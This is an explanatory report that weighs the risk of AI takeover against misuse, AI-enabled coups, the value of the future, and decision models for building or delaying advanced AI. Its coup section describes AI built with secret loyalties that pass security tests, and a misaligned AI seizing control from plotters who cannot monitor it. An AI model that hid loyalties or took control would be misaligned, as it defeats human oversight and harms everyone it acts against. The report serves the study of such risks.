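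A very capable AI could also refuse to help with misuse, and would be hard to trick if it firmly intended to resist. But few customers want an assistant that resists them, and many safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. If an AI lets its makers change its goals, a thief or dictator who gains control of it can change them too.

Alignment research can still be worthwhile even if it makes misuse more likely, because it can lower the total risk. In an invented example, better alignment cuts the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 5% but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 8%. If only one of these can happen, the total risk falls from 22% to 13%. Misuse grows from about a tenth of that total to more than half, so preventing it becomes more urgent than preventing takeover.

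### When both risks can fall together

The risks of accidents and misuse both fall if an AI has acceptable goals and keeps them when under pressure. Research on robustness tries to make AI behave the same way in unfamiliar situations and when someone is trying to manipulate it, which guards against both risks. But if the goals are wrong from the start, robustness makes them harder to fix. AI control limits the harm an AI can do even if its goals are harmful, for example by having other systems check its actions. This could also reduce misuse, provided the checks apply to the people giving the orders too. Giving an AI tasks with a clear end, rather than goals it can pursue without limit, may also weaken its reasons to seek power without making it more useful to people who would misuse it.

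Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social measures are more promising, because they rarely raise one risk while lowering the other. When companies or countries are not racing, they have less reason to skip safety work of any kind. Outside risk assessments, liability for harm, and identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power should also help with both risks.

Whether to publish a model's weights is harder to judge. Publishing them lets independent researchers study the model and stops a few companies from monopolising it, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. The best policy may therefore change as models grow more capable. Spreading access to a weak model limits its makers' power with little risk, but if a model could help someone kill millions, one malicious user could be enough to cause those deaths.

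### How a small group could seize power

Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI more capable than people could remove this protection. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass security tests and later take part in a coup. A few officials could also keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Forethought's summary of the report names the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that coups could happen in established democracies too.

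Davidson describes three routes to an AI-enabled coup in Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025). Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. AI that follows the law should be a strong defence against an open military coup, but it protects less against an elected leader who changes the law one step at a time.

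The post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as AI models with strong hacking skills spread, disrupting a country's politics will take fewer people. That seems right, but attacking a power grid at a critical moment is much easier than governing a country afterwards.

A human coup that begins in the aligned case may also end in an AI takeover. A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* post points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power while having few people to monitor it, so a misaligned system could take control for itself.

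### How the seizure could become permanent

Past dictatorships have ended because rulers died, heirs changed course, subjects rebelled or rivals invaded. MacAskill explains how advanced AI could remove each of these causes:

- Rulers could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the army and police, and store copies in many places. To check that later versions had not drifted, they could restart an original copy and ask it.
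- They might live indefinitely, through medicine or by running their minds on computers.
- They could design new AIs, and perhaps new people, to approve of the regime, which would then need little surveillance or force.
- If the regime controlled the whole world, it would have no foreign rivals. If it settled other star systems first, distance might make them too hard to conquer.

A regime need not have all of this at the start. It might be secure for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. Like a global prohibition, it can last forever only if the risk of its ending falls fast enough. If its chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. Even if the chance stays at 10% per period, the regime has a 35% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

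There are few estimates of how likely any of this is. Christiano's 15% for other irreversible damage, which includes permanent dictatorship, implies a rough upper limit, on his view, of about 19% if AI does not take over (0.15 divided by 0.78). The chance of dictatorship alone should be lower, because a coup in one country is still far from an existential catastrophe. As an example with invented numbers, a 10% chance of a successful AI-enabled coup in a leading country, a 40% chance that the regime then came to dominate the world, and a 50% chance that it lasted forever would give a risk of 2%. The last two steps are easy to overlook.

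A permanent dictatorship might also not be an existential catastrophe if the ruler were kind and willing to listen. MacAskill expects a dictator to be neither, because people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic, and nobody could force them to answer criticism.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. These safeguards can conflict with efforts to slow AI down. A country or project that is far ahead has time to pause for safety work, but its lead also gives it enormous power. MacAskill prefers dividing power among companies within the leading country or among several democracies, or building AGI in a single international project.

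### Why survival may secure only part of the value

Suppose that nobody seizes power and AI stays aligned. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this world might achieve only a tiny part of what was possible.

One reason is that people who stay in one solar system leave some 20 billion galaxies unused. Another is that digital minds could make up most of the population and belong to owners who care little about their welfare. The people in charge could also be wrong about what makes a life good. No choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, because a universe of minds that feel only bliss loses most of its value if knowledge and friendship matter, while a universe of varied and accomplished lives wastes most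 of its resources if only bliss matters. People also often fail to notice a moral catastrophe while living in it, as in most societies that kept slaves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors rather than a sum:

V = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. The factors might be population size, the treatment of digital minds, the quality of lives, the variety of lives, and freedom from suffering.

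| Scores on the five factors | Average score | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| All 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Four at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.04 |

A civilisation that does fairly well on every factor gets 0.17, and one that does superbly on four factors but makes one serious moral error gets 0.04. If the score for each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and the best one in a thousand futures are worth at least 0.48.

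This changes what is worth working on. Suppose the aligned case has a 10% risk of a worthless future and is otherwise worth 0.17, so its average value is about 0.15. Removing the whole risk would add 0.017, but raising just one factor from 0.7 to 0.8 would add 0.022. The difference is larger with MacAskill's figures from the first section, 80% for survival and 0.1 for the value of what follows. Guaranteeing survival adds 0.02, while making every surviving future perfect adds 0.72, which is 36 times as much. But nobody knows how to make the future perfect, and MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against giving such work priority over survival.

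### Objections to the argument

Multiplying the scores is an assumption, since some goods may add up instead. The scores are also unlikely to be independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well will probably do better on other questions too. If all five scores were the same random number, the average value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03, which is still far below the maximum of 1.

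Another objection is that a good future might be easy to reach because value has an upper limit. A hundred billion wonderful lives could then be close to the best possible outcome, and filling more galaxies would add little. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most versions of this view are more demanding than they seem. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to bring the total near the limit, so extra good lives still count almost fully. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and good and bad things count separately, one star's worth of misery among 10²² stars could cancel more than half the value.

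The version that does make good futures easy subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Strangely, this implies that if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out a larger number of happy ones, adding a single happy solar system would raise that future from worthless to nearly ideal.

But unlimited views have an implication that seems at least as hard to accept. They rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, someone gives equal weight to three views, one unlimited view that values that utopia at 0.0001 and two limited views that value it at 0.8. The utopia's average value is then 0.53. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour other ways of comparing the views, which give the unlimited view more influence, but they admit that the choice of method can reverse the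 answer. Someone who finds limited views plausible can reasonably expect much more from the aligned case than MacAskill does.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead people to the best future, even with superintelligent advisers to correct their mistakes. A surprising number of people who read drafts of their essays were more optimistic, and thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it. But if there are objective moral truths, people may learn them and not care, or avoid learning them. Without such truths, people who start from different values may never agree, however long they reflect. Even two committed utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best. Great wealth does not seem to make people altruistic either, since billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5%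 return.

Trade is a better reason for hope, because it does not require everyone to agree. As in Greenblatt's argument about distant galaxies, people with different values could each get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists might be ten times as common among people who want ever more resources as in the whole population. If 1% of all people were altruists, altruists would then be about 10% of the bidders for distant galaxies. They would still need to have the right values, and the other bidders might want those galaxies just as much.

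Threats could undo these gains. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats to cause suffering, and suffering counted 100 times as much as happiness, the future as a whole would be worse than an empty universe. Trade can also fail if a small group holds all the power, because the group may not include anyone with the right values.

In 2022 MacAskill thought a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 1% of the possible value on average. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the case for convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after more analysis.

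## Combining the estimates: build, delay or never build

Comparing building advanced AI, delaying it and never building it requires a probability and a value for each scenario. Few people have published figures that cover every scenario. Soares has given rough odds for how good the future would be in each, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford has sorted the possible states of the world in 2100 into these scenarios.

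### Soares's seven bins

In a 2022 essay, Soares sorts futures into seven bins by how well they use the part of the universe that humanity could reach. The last two columns below give his odds, converted to percentages, if humanity never develops superintelligence and never greatly enhances its own intelligence.

| Bin | Meaning | Unaided humans who keep control | Unaided humans overall |
|---|---|---|---|
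| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Worse, but at least as good as filling the universe with wonderful human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious meh | Worse, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
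| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

The two columns differ because Soares gives unaided humans only a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of the universe. He gives a 50% chance that aliens take it and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does.

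Soares bases his argument for expecting aliens on when humans appeared. If intelligent life rarely evolves, our species should have arisen at a random point in the universe's history, but if it evolves easily, expanding civilisations soon occupy most of the available space, so any new species has to arise early. Humans seem to have arisen fairly early, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became possible, which Soares treats as weak to moderate evidence that aliens are common. The nearest are probably more than 100 million light-years away, and we might not meet them for hundreds of millions of years. But he expects them to arrive with the most powerful minds that physics allows, and unaided humanity would have no defence.

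Soares thinks an alien takeover would usually be much better than a takeover by misaligned AI, because evolution is more likely than AI training to produce minds that care about some of the same things as people. If alien-built misaligned AI always leads to "unconscious meh", his figures imply that aliens with aligned AI have about a 40% chance of a "pretty good" future and about a 50% chance of one of the two "meh" outcomes, with the rest mostly weak dystopia.

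He is far more confident about the two cases in which humans build superintelligence. If it is aligned, he puts the chance of utopia at practically 100%. If it is misaligned, he is nearly sure of "unconscious meh", partly because he is 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. All these figures are rough, and he expects to find some of them inconsistent on reflection. He thinks it implausible that humanity will never build superintelligence, but he discusses that case to explain why he wants people to delay superintelligence until they have solved alignment, rather than give it up.

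Soares is nearly certain that aligned AI would lead to utopia, largely because of how he defines the aligned case. He assumes that people have solved every problem in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want, which rules out an AI that faithfully serves people with poor values. This report's aligned case includes futures with such an AI, and MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% for the value of a surviving civilisation shows how much difference they could make.

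His confidence about misaligned AI can also be challenged. Barnett thinks such an AI would probably be conscious. One reader of the essay put the probability of weak dystopia at 30%, because developers often train AI on goals that involve people but aren't quite what people want, and pursuing a slightly wrong goal very hard can end badly. The argument about aliens is the most speculative, since it depends on when one species arrived and a guess about how early that was.

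### Wildeford's forecast for 2100

In 2023 Wildeford gave a "very tentative" forecast of the state of the world at the end of 2100. The last column shows which of the three scenarios is closest to each outcome.

| World in 2100 | Probability | Nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly like 2023, allowing for ordinary change | 73% | Never built |
| A rogue AI controls the world | 9% | Misaligned |
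| A rogue AI has killed everyone | 1% | Misaligned |
| AI is aligned and the future is really great | 5% | Aligned |
| Good for humans, but with another moral disaster, such as abuse of digital minds | 6% | Aligned |
| A dictatorship that someone created by misusing AI | 4% | Aligned |
| Everyone has died from another cause | 2% | Any |

On this reading, the forecast gives a 10% chance of misaligned AI and a 15% chance of aligned AI, so AI is misaligned in 40% of the worlds where it is built. Only a third of the aligned worlds turn out really great. Wildeford expects people to survive most takeovers, at least until 2100. His figures imply that 10% of takeovers cause extinction by then, whereas Greenblatt's estimate is 25% within 300 years.

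The 73% is the easiest figure to dispute. Wildeford defines this outcome as one with neither existential disaster nor explosive growth (the world economy growing by more than 30% a year). AI could do nearly all human cognitive work without causing growth that fast, if factories, laws or a shortage of energy held the economy back. Some of the 73% therefore belongs under "aligned". If half of it does, the probability that AI is misaligned, given that it is built, falls from 40% to 16%.

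AI progress since 2023 is a reason to lower the 73% itself. If it fell to 30% and the other outcomes rose in proportion, the probability of misaligned AI would rise from 10% to 26%. Expecting faster progress therefore raises the overall estimate of takeover risk by 2100, while moving ordinary-looking worlds into the aligned case lowers the estimated risk if people build AI.

### When building beats never building

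Wildeford gives probabilities without values, and Soares gives odds for how good each case is without the chance that it happens. To decide whether to build, we need both. Let A be the average value of the aligned case, M that of the misaligned case and N that of never building, on the same scale as before, where a lifeless universe is 0. If p is the chance that AI is misaligned once people build it, building is better than never building when

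(1 − p) × A + p × M > N

As long as A is greater than M, this is the same as

p < (A − N) / (A − M)

The top of the fraction is what people gain if they build AI and it is aligned. The bottom is the difference between success and failure. The values below are illustrative.

| A | N | M | Build if the chance of misalignment is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
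| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | No chance is low enough |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

In the first row, a world without AI is worth so little that even an 85% chance of misalignment would be acceptable. In the second row, the misaligned outcome is much worse than an empty universe, which more than halves the highest acceptable chance of misalignment.

In the third row, never building is better than building even if alignment is certain to succeed. Someone might think this if they expect people with aligned AI to spread suffering through space, as Tomasik fears, or if they expect a permanent dictatorship. Conversely, if M is higher than N, and A is higher still, building is better however likely misalignment is. A utilitarian might accept this if they expect misaligned AIs to create many happy minds and a world without AI to stay small.

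The last two rows use a value for the aligned case within MacAskill's 5–10% range. When all three values are this low, a small change in N changes the limit a great deal. Raising N from 0.05 to 0.07 cuts the limit from 75% to 25%, and nobody can estimate the value of a world without AI that precisely.

The rule also shows how much Soares's argument about aliens matters. Suppose a strong utopia is worth 1, a weak utopia 0.1, a "pretty good" future 0.01, and the other bins about zero. Unaided humans are then worth about 0.05 overall, and the limit is 95%. Without the threat from aliens, they are worth about 0.21, and the limit falls to 79%. Soares thinks ruin is more than 90% likely on the present course, so by his figures, never building would be better than building now if there were no threat from aliens. With that threat, the two options are close, and building later, with better odds,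 is clearly best.

### What a delay has to achieve

A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of misalignment enough to pay for what people lose by waiting. Let p₀ be the chance if they build now, p₁ the chance if they build after the delay, and d the chance that some other existential catastrophe, worth zero, happens in the meantime. If V₀ is the average value of building now, waiting is better when

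p₀ − p₁ > [d / (1 − d)] × V₀ / (A − M)

With the values in the first row of the table and a 30% chance of misalignment, building now is worth 0.365. At the pessimistic background risk of 1 in 15 per century, a ten-year delay has a 0.7% chance of ending in some other catastrophe. To make up for that risk, the delay has to lower the chance of misalignment by only about 0.6 percentage points, from 30% to 29.4%. A delay of a century would have to lower it by about 5.8 points.

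The formula leaves out the ways a delay can go wrong. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that progress is explosive when it ends. Or a pause that governments meant to be short might never end.

The last of these can count against delay much more than background risk does. If a ten-year delay has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, it has to lower the chance of misalignment by about 3.7 points to be worthwhile, rather than 0.6. Permanence is a disadvantage only because building now is worth more than never building in the example, so someone who thinks never building is better would see it as an advantage.

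How a pause comes about therefore matters as well as its length. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, a company with a lead of only a few months can't pause for long. An international ban is less likely to push development into military projects, but more likely to last too long, since nobody would be left to continue development.

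A safety technique can also make things worse by encouraging people to build sooner. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. If a developer will launch any system with a risk below 50%, a new technique that lowers the risk from 60% to 40% will lead the developer to launch, exposing everyone else to a 40% risk that they would not otherwise have faced.

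### Counting only the people alive now

Bostrom's paper asks when superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He sets aside future generations, along with aliens, digital minds and other exotic considerations. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once, with probability x, or keeps the yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

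(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive is going to die anyway without some such breakthrough.

His next model lets people wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe now, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best time to launch is

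t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if that comes out negative. People should wait as long as another year of safety work saves more of them from a failed launch than ordinary causes of death would kill in that year.

We can adapt Bostrom's formula to the view that counts all future generations, which he leaves for later work. On that view, individual deaths during the wait matter much less, because other people are born and live good lives in their place. The main danger of waiting is that humanity is destroyed. So m₀ becomes the yearly background risk of that happening, about 0.07% if the risk is 1 in 15 per century, and m₁ becomes zero if superintelligence ends that risk.

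The first column of delays below comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second comes from this adaptation. Both assume that the risk from AI falls by 10% a year.

| Risk if launched now | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for all generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 19 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 33 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 41 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 46 years |

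People who hold the two views can agree on every fact about AI and still recommend very different delays, because a year of waiting is about 36 times as bad on the first view as on the second. If the background risk is ten times lower, the best delay for all generations at a 20% initial risk rises from 33 years to 54. Bostrom had already shown in a 2003 paper that even very long delays could be best for all generations if they lowered existential risk.

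The second column probably overstates progress in safety research, since the risk may not keep falling by 10% a year for decades. Bostrom allows for this in a more detailed model. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test it and use it to help with the research, and then to slow down as they run out of easier problems. In his model, the best plan for people alive now is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

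The case for pausing late, when research is most productive, also applies under the view that counts everyone, but the case for hurrying beforehand mostly doesn't, because it depends on saving people who would otherwise die waiting.

Different assumptions can also change the answer for people alive now. If they care 3% less about each successive year, and safety never improves, they should never launch at a 50% risk. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, they should launch at that risk straight away. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving their interests extra weight would favour an earlier launch.

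In the paper's most developed model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and each safety test gives some evidence. The best plan is then to base the launch date on the test results instead of fixing it in advance. Developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails. This plan only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

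The 97% limit applies to the risk of human deaths, not the risk of misalignment. Bostrom argues that people might accept an even higher chance of misalignment, plausibly up to 100%, because misaligned AI might not kill everyone. This assumes that survivors would get the long lives that aligned AI was supposed to provide, but an AI that gives up almost nothing by sparing people might not cure ageing for them.

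One critic points out that the paper lets its "probability of doom" stand for the share of people who die. Under the simple model, killing 97% of humanity would then be acceptable if the other 3% each lived 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Most people would find that appalling. A lottery in which everybody has the same chance is arguably fairer than choosing the victims, but people don't usually think it acceptable to enter others in one without asking them, and adding up life-years can't explain why.

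People also want things for others, such as good lives for their children and a future for humanity, and a count of their own life-years leaves these out. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. He thinks the implications of the view he analysed are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible and complex view. In the paper itself, he also warns that it doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

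Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. On Bostrom's model, people his age have more reason than the young to want an early launch, so his objection shows that someone's view of the danger can outweigh the effect of their age.

### Jones on growth and extinction

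The economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for the sake of being richer. In his simplest model, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year that people use it. They should keep using it while

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, people should stop when v reaches 10.

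How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. The parameter γ measures this.

| Assumption | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of 1%, γ = 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Yearly risk of 1%, γ = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Yearly risk of 2%, either value of γ | 0 | None | 0% |

Jones says the yearly risks are made up, but the pattern is informative. Doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none. When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth would justify little risk, because a person's well-being has an upper limit and Americans today are already fairly close to it. Poorer people are further from that limit and would accept more risk.

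If AI also lowers ordinary death rates, much larger extinction risks can become acceptable even when γ is high, because people stand to gain years of life as well as lose them. The same effect drives Bostrom's results.

Unlike Bostrom, Jones includes the future in the simple model. He assumes a constant population that enjoys the higher consumption forever, so a longer future increases both the possible gains from AI and the possible losses, and the two effects cancel. Caring more about future generations therefore changes nothing in that model. It matters once waiting can make AI safer, because people can then have the same gains later at a lower risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. After a 2025 correction to the code, the results showed that some pause is best in certain cases where the original results had shown none.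 In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists among his sources a later paper on how much people should spend to reduce the risk.

### Why the inputs can't be set separately

The same facts can affect the chance of a ban, the chance of misalignment and the value of each outcome, so estimating each one separately and then combining them in a formula can give the wrong answer. For example, governments are more likely to ban AI if it looks dangerous, so the worlds in which people still build it are, on average, ones in which it looked safer.

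To see the size of the effect, suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, AI that people build has a 60% chance of being misaligned, and warning signs give a global prohibition a 40% chance of success. If it is easy, the chances are 10% and 5%. Before anyone knows whether there will be a ban, the average chance of misalignment is 35%. Among the worlds that build AI, it is

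(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.29

The probability of the misaligned case is then 22.8%. Multiplying the 77.5% chance of no ban by the average of 35% would give 27.1%, which is too high.

The link can also run the other way. Countries locked in a race are less likely to agree on a ban and more likely to neglect safety. Suppose cooperative and racing worlds are equally likely, with a 40% chance of a ban and a 10% chance of misalignment in cooperative worlds, and a 5% chance of a ban and a 60% chance of misalignment in racing worlds. The chance of misalignment would be 35% if every world built AI, but it is 41% among the worlds that do. Both effects seem real, and it isn't clear which is larger. A forecaster should at least decide whether a failed ban would mean that AI looked safe or that governments couldn't cooperate.

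The values also depend on each other. Jones observes that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity, so a forecaster who raises A because they expect AI to be very powerful should probably raise p too. M can also fall as p falls, if partial success at alignment makes near misses more likely.

N also depends on why AI is never built. Governments that managed to enforce a ban for centuries would probably be better than average at preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A world that never builds AI because civilization collapsed first is worth far less. The average value of all worlds without AI is therefore a poor guide to what a successful ban would achieve.

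Someone deciding whether to build should use the chance of misalignment in the world as they find it, rather than the average for all worlds that build. In the earlier example, alignment is either hard or easy, and with the values in the second row of the break-even table, the limit is 40%. If people must decide before learning anything, the chance of misalignment is 35%, so building is worth 0.15 on average, compared with 0.10 for never building. If they could first find out whether alignment is hard or easy, they would build only if it were easy, and the average would rise to 0.25. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI safer, as long as people learn from it how dangerous AI is and are still able to stop.
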